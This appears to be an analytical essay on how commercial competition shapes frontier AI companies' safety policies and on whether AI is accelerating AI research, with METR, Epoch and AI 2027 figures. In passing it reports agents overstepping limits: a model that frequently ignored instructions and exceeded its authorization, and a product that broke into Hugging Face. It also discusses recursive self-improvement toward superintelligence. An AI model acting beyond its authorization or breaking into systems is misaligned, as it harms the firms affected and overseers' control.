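The most direct test would be to watch how rivals respond when one company slows down. Anthropic has begun a 14-day waiting period and delayed the start of a training run by six weeks. Evaluators inside the other companies could record whether those companies then slowed their own research, sped it up or carried on as before. In Gan's main case, rivals should hardly react to a small act of restraint but should slow somewhat after a large one. A few weeks may be too short to tell a reaction from ordinary changes of plan, so a longer delay would be more informative.

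Evaluators could also replace some assumed numbers with measured ones. Each company knows how it divides its computing power between capability research, safety and customers, and how long it holds a finished model before releasing it. If the division of computing power barely changes when a rival gets ahead, competition has less effect than Gan supposes. If unreleased models stay hidden for many months, the agreements that Fudenberg and Koh describe would be harder to keep.

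Researchers could use past sales to estimate the value of being first. They could check how many customers a company gained by releasing the best model a month before its rivals, and how many stayed after a rival overtook it. If most of them left, being first would be worth less than company heads seem to believe, though they might keep racing until they changed their minds.

A better experiment would vary the amount of competition. Some participants would develop the technology alone and others against one or more rivals, with the same rewards for speed. In some groups, an accident would cost every participant money. If people who played alone took just as many risks, the cause would be the rewards rather than the rivalry.

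The models depend most on the hazard rate, which is also the hardest quantity to measure. No frontier AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so companies cannot observe how often this happens. Reports of near misses would help if companies had to disclose all of them, along with how much testing they had done. Without such records, two companies could accept the same equations and still disagree about whether slowing down was in their interest.

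## How the companies have behaved under commercial pressure

Frontier companies have now left enough of a record to test the claim that competition makes them less cautious. The record includes their accounts, release dates, successive versions of their safety rules, and several occasions when they held a model back. Only some of it fits the claim.

### The bills and the release dates

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public. It had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of that loss was an accounting charge on financing agreements. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $567 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).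 Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the change mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. If revenue stayed at the last quarter's level, the next four quarters would bring in $68 billion, which would not cover that $70 billion, let alone salaries. The company is therefore counting on growth, and its quarterly growth had just slowed from about 144% to 47%. Even at 20% a quarter, it would bring in about $110 billion over the next four quarters, so it is in no immediate trouble. But revenue can keep rising only while customers want its models, and signing contracts on this scale has made any later slowdown more expensive for Anthropic.

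Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. The new shareholders cannot order the company to hurry. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through a company of the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). Shareholders can still sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares.

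New models came out quickly all autumn. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists a new Claude model in September, another in October and two more on 9 November. These counts exaggerate the pace at the frontier, because companies sell cheaper and smaller versions alongside their best model. Neon, the last of Google's four, ranked below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A short gap between releases also doesn't prove that testing was hasty, since a company can test several models at once.

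### How the written rules changed

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model whose risk it still rated above medium with safeguards in place. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it on 15 April 2025. In announcing the new version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, saying it had to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

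OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than a rival's. The last condition should stop two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company able to build a dangerous model. The third condition becomes easier to meet once a rival has put a dangerous ability on the market, because a second model with the same ability adds less risk, yet this is when people would most want the condition to hold.

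The same revision dropped compulsory tests of whether models could spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025). Competition is a less obvious explanation here. OpenAI said it would deal with political misuse through its terms of service and by monitoring users, and it may have thought tests before release were the wrong tool.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. In the second version, a year later, Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following"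 the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic says it gave up the rule because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the rule because it expected to fall behind if it paused, before any rival had forced the choice.

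A promise to delay still applies in certain cases involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
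| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a serious effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. Critics of competition worry about this case most, and the industry is in a close race now. In November, Epoch AI found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models roughly level. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, in force since July.

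Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to "reinforce what has worked well" and to make its decisions more transparent. The claim about transparency has some substance, because the company must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models create anyway, the report must compare Anthropic with those competitors, and both the board and the trust must approve. Outsiders will then be able to see how competition affected a decision without having to infer it.

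Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he would rather see it break them openly than silently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks, though the company judges its own explanation.

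Anthropic's stated reason, competition, also calls for a little caution, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a rule was unworkable. The company does admit this a few pages later, where it says it had found fixed lists of required safeguards "overly rigid". Competition can explain why it stopped promising to pause, but it stopped specifying in advance which safeguards each level of capability would need because the lists were too rigid.

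### Testing, and an outside set of grades

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, giving some testers only days where GPT-4's testers had six months. Automated tests account for part of the reduction, and a fast test can be as good as a slow one, but nobody outside the company could check whether these were. That spring Google published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could first use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a document, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

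The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent systematic comparison of the companies. Seven experts graded nine companies in July on evidence collected up to 3 June. Institute staff gathered public documents and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The experts chose how to weigh the indicators. Each domain grade is the average of the experts' marks, and the overall score is the average of the domain grades, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C. The table leaves out three of the domains.

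| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
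| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. xAI is now part of SpaceXAI. OpenAI's grade has dropped from the C+ it had in December 2025, but the drop means little because its new score is only 0.02 below a C+.

The low marks partly reflect who gave them. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that ban. Several panellists are prominent critics of the industry. A different panel might have given Bs for the same evidence, though it would probably have ranked the companies in much the same order. The grades also depend on disclosure, since a company that takes precautions without disclosing them looks the same as one that takes none.

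Some of the specific findings are more useful than the grades. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to test whether its flagship model helps people do serious harm, and almost none had let anyone truly independent review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use". Seven weeks after evidence collection ended, the Hugging Face break-in showed how much can go wrong before a model is released.

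The panel also found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates don't fully support that, because OpenAI had introduced its clause on rivals ten months earlier. But Anthropic did give up the strictest promise, which had been the best example anyone could hold up to the other companies.

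The companies that are behind generally score worst, as we would expect if the pressure to catch up made them careless. But they also have less money for safety staff, which could also explain their scores. Management evidently matters as well as position in the race, because Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, although both were trying to catch the same three leaders.

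### Times when companies held back

On 7 April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The figures come from *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026), a Euronews timeline of the year. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports Amodei's disclosure in October that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February but released one to the public only in June, which he counts as a delay of about four months. Some of that time would have gone on testing anyway, so the real sacrifice was smaller. Sacks accused the company of "scare tactics". The announcement certainly brought publicity, but that is a poor explanation for why Anthropic turned away nearly every customer for two months.

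The dispute with the Pentagon harmed Anthropic more visibly. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering federal agencies to stop using its technology, though a judge later put the order on hold. Three days before the order, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. It had already changed its position on military work before then. The institute's panel noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

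OpenAI halted some of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. This shows that a frontier company can pause work while competing with rivals and survive. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop before an incident, since most would halt work after discovering that their own product had broken into another firm.

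On 28 September OpenAI also abandoned plans for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that frequently ignored instructions. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization". The decision served both safety and sales, because few customers would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Anthropic announced in November that it would postpone its next training run by six weeks. No particular incident prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it, according to Amodei. Two other measures may prove more important. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A company short of skilled people gives up a good deal by moving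 them off its main product. Anthropic had also delayed some releases because the filters that catch misuse were not good enough, according to passages of Amodei's essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened that day, despite the six-week delay. One morning's price is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays, and they may have thought six weeks trivial. A much longer delay would be a better test.

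### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a company showing such restraint can counter it with a "race to the top". Others can use the safety techniques it publishes. If it adopts a responsible practice, good engineers may prefer to work there, and rivals then copy the practice to avoid losing them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested".

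Companies copy each other constantly, so imitation alone would not show that Amodei is right. Ordinary competition already spreads any precaution that customers will pay for. Amodei's process would differ from ordinary competition if rivals adopted a burdensome practice that neither customers nor the law yet demanded, and kept it when it became inconvenient.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for his argument. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, before any law required one. OpenAI had been preparing its own before Anthropic published, so imitation may not fully explain the spread. Four companies have since weakened or abandoned the promise to pause, which would have restricted them more than any other part of the frameworks. The practice of publishing a framework spread and lasted because it is easy to do. The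 retreat from pausing spread among the same companies, and a leader's example can presumably encourage that too.

Embedded evaluators would be a harder test of whether companies follow a rival's example, because they see company secrets and can report embarrassing findings. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have employee-like access at Anthropic, and Altman has promised evaluators the same at OpenAI. But within weeks of Anthropic's commitment, the White House accord urged similar steps on the whole industry. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has since given frontier companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the practice spreads now, nobody will be able to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed. Amodei could fairly answer that an example also works by showing officials what they can reasonably require.

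Anthropic has the most influence on its rivals when it leads, but Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of nine complaints, including $500 billion of computing deals and Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research, and suggested that Anthropic's staff would call the same conduct greed if OpenAI were responsible. Several safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Settling the dispute would require weighing the safety practices that rivals adopted because of Anthropic against the number of months by which it sped up everyone's progress, and no one has measured either.

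### What competition explains and what governments do

Competition has most clearly affected the companies' written promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their rules depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic openly named competition as the problem. Anthropic kept a promise to delay when it is safely ahead or its rivals are careful too, which a low regard for safety would not explain.

The companies' conduct is harder to explain by competition alone. In November 2026, with no promise to pause in place, Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, so the weaker text did not immediately produce weaker behaviour. Accidents and governments also account for several of the delays. Two government interventions do not count as voluntary restraint: the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted until the end of June, and the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6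 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

Some of the companies' new documents are also a response to law. OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules. Because legislation prompted it, the document isn't proof that the market is producing a race to the top.

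Shorter testing is the most doubtful sign of commercial pressure. Rivalry is a natural explanation, but better tools would also shorten tests, and companies rarely publish how many days they spent testing or what they skipped. If the embedded evaluators logged the testing time for each model, they could check whether it shrinks when a rival is about to release a model.

### Why they do not simply agree

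The heads of the leading companies say they would rather slow down together, but an agreement to do so could well be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output much like one to fix prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Competitors can't easily defend an agreement by saying it protects the public. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 1978. Agreements on common safety standards are more likely to be legal, because courts usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

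On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and Google's release of four models in seven weeks weakens their case. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing dates and limits with one another.

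Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use talks about pace to keep prices up or newcomers out. However, while the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, such guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who were the ones that sued in September.

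Companies can still do a lot without an antitrust exemption. Each may slow down alone, and together they may lobby for a law that slows them all, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman have been doing. A company may also match its rival's pace, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing data on how fast their AI is advancing. They disagree about which unit to measure speed in and when to slow down, and an exemption would not resolve either disagreement.

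## How fast capabilities are rising, and whether AI can speed up its own development

There is no natural unit for the speed of AI progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot agree on one. A model may improve a lot at algebra and hardly at all at judging a research plan. The two best-known measures come from Epoch AI, a research group, and METR, which now has evaluators inside Anthropic. Both show fast improvement, but it is harder to tell whether the improvement is speeding up and how much of it comes from AI doing the research.

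### Epoch's index

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks. Suppose one model takes only an easy test, another only a hard test, and a third both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to compare the first two. Epoch AI makes all these comparisons at once, estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. It uses more than three dozen benchmarks and at least four scores for each model.

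The size of a point is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another model's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out fourteen months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025.

Epoch AI calculates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The best models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and found that progress on METR's measure had also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. AI progress has therefore already accelerated once, but probably because of a new way of training models rather than because AI was doing the research.

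After that, the trend stayed linear for two years. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it was released in September 2026, almost exactly on the trend. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The trend implied about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174, so the new model was at the top of the expected range.

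Some of that jump probably comes from changes in the scale. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can move old scores by a few points. By November, Astra's score had moved from 166 to 169. The five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra is a more reliable measure. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain should take about four months, but this one took about two. One model is not enough to establish a new trend, though another gain this fast would be hard to dismiss.

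A single score also hides uneven skills. Lee's separate indices put Astra at 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The software engineering score probably matters more to a company that wants AI to do AI research.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

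Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

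| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR (2026) found in its first dataset that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Doubling sped up towards the end of that period. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that it was roughly four months by June 2026.

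The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than this suggests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 68 hours by early December, nearly two working weeks. Starting from the ends of the interval instead gives 30 and 373 hours.

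METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The exponential growth has continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

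The human times are a weak point. When METR enlarged its test suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is therefore reasonable to trust the growth rate more than any particular horizon estimate.

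However, the same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models moved through the easier range at around the time their time horizons began doubling faster in 2024, which may explain part of that acceleration. It cannot explain the fast doubling since, because the best models already had time horizons above 30 minutes by early 2025.

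### Who does the research at the companies

In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The increase in research must be far smaller. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing could speed up the other half, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's figures. A 45-fold increase means either that much of the new code is worth less than the old or that AI has also taken over other parts of the job, and probably both are true.

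Anthropic has also tried to measure those other parts. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a serious weakness because "leading" is a matter of judgement. If a person chooses the question and an agent spends three days answering it, either could count as the leader. In tests on its own work, Epoch found that models rated their own output above better work by people. Such bias could easily turn 15% into 26%, but it would be unlikely to produce the whole rise from under 1% unless Anthropic changed the rater in between.

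In another experiment, Anthropic looked at difficult moments in real research sessions, when somebody had to decide what to try next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, The Next Web reported. Research consists largely of such decisions, so this measure is more informative than counting lines of code.

OpenAI has offered a milestone instead of a percentage. In October 2025 Altman set a goal of having an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. OpenAI is a poor judge of whether its own system meets that goal. Google DeepMind published an early measured example of AI speeding up AI development in May 2025. Its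 AlphaEvolve system found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. Neither OpenAI's milestone nor DeepMind's 1% can be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

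METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

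METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the explanation was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

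The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Part of the reason could also be that Anthropic was catching up. In Epoch's public scores, its best model was three points behind Google's in November 2025 and held the record by the following June. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier, partly by learning what its rivals already know. This would explain why Anthropic sped up while Epoch's overall trend stayed straight. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), argues instead that the acceleration shows only when one counts unreleased models, which Epoch's trend leaves out.

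The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety framework, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the same report stated this less confidently, and that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic now says in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The uncertainty range,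 from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to date the crossing.

### When faster research feeds on itself

A twofold speed-up could be a single step up, or the beginning of something that keeps getting faster. Economists who study growth have an equation that separates the two cases. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI methods, so that doubling *A* means getting the same results from half the computing power, and let *R* stand for research effort. Then

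d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) · *R*^*λ*.

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for example because they duplicate one another's work.

While people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because methods that are twice as good let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, and each doubling then takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. The table sets *β* at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

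| *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 years |

When *λ* is 1.2, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out must eventually stop the process. When *λ* is 0.8, AI still does all the research and improves, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

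Researchers estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* from historical data. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of the effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, which gives a ratio of 5. Their figures imply a ratio of about a third for the US economy as a whole. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. Because that range includes values well below and well above 1, it leaves the question open.

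### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that research effort depends equally on labour *L* and experimental computing power *C*, so that *R* = *L*^½ · *C*^½. If AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay the same, *λ* is effectively halved. In the table's accelerating case, *λ* falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Progress would then speed up only if the original *λ*/*β* were above 2, which is higher than most estimates for software.

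There are two good replies. First, companies are buying chips rapidly, so *C* is not fixed, though it cannot grow as fast as the number of copies of a program. Second, better methods let many experiments use less computing power, so a company can do more with the chips it already has. If methods improved enough for *C* to grow in proportion to *A*, the original *λ* would apply. How far this works depends on whether small experiments can answer the important questions. Some findings appear only when a company trains a model at full size, and smarter researchers cannot make that training much faster.

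Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same square-root rule to work backwards from METR's finding. Capabilities grow partly through better methods and partly through more training compute. If each used to contribute about half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Squaring that range implies that researchers are working four to nine times as fast. Because the easy ideas are running out, Cotra's best guess for today is slightly higher, at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

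The agreement is less impressive than it looks. When Anthropic based an earlier argument on a staff survey, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. The calculation can also support the skeptics' case. If AI has made researchers ten times as fast but progress has only doubled, then the time experiments take and the difficulty of finding new ideas are already offsetting most of the benefit.

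METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its bottleneck analysis is among the parts Anthropic removed. Cotra extrapolates the trend to superintelligence within a year, but calls this extrapolation naive. A limit on chips would not necessarily make progress slow. According to The Decoder, one of Anthropic's scenarios is full recursive self-improvement, with its pace limited only by computing power.

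### "AI 2027" so far

The best-known attempt to put dates on this process is *AI 2027*, which follows an imaginary company whose models take over more and more of its research. For each stage, *AI 2027* gives a multiplier, which is how many times faster the company's methods improve than they would if people worked without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What the company's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
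| Early 2026 | Help substantially with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Do the work of a strong research engineer | 3 |
| March 2027 | Surpass the best human coders | 4 |
| September 2027 | Surpass the best human AI researchers | 50 |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | |

Progress soon fell behind the scenario's measurable targets. The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 75%, as a reader noted in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Another reader noted that GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, whereas the scenario's fastest curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had forecast.

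By then the team had also published a new model, in December 2025, that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous one, mainly because the team now expected smaller gains from partly automated research. METR's assessment suggests that the earlier model may have been closer to right about those gains. Greenblatt, one of the better-informed forecasters, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

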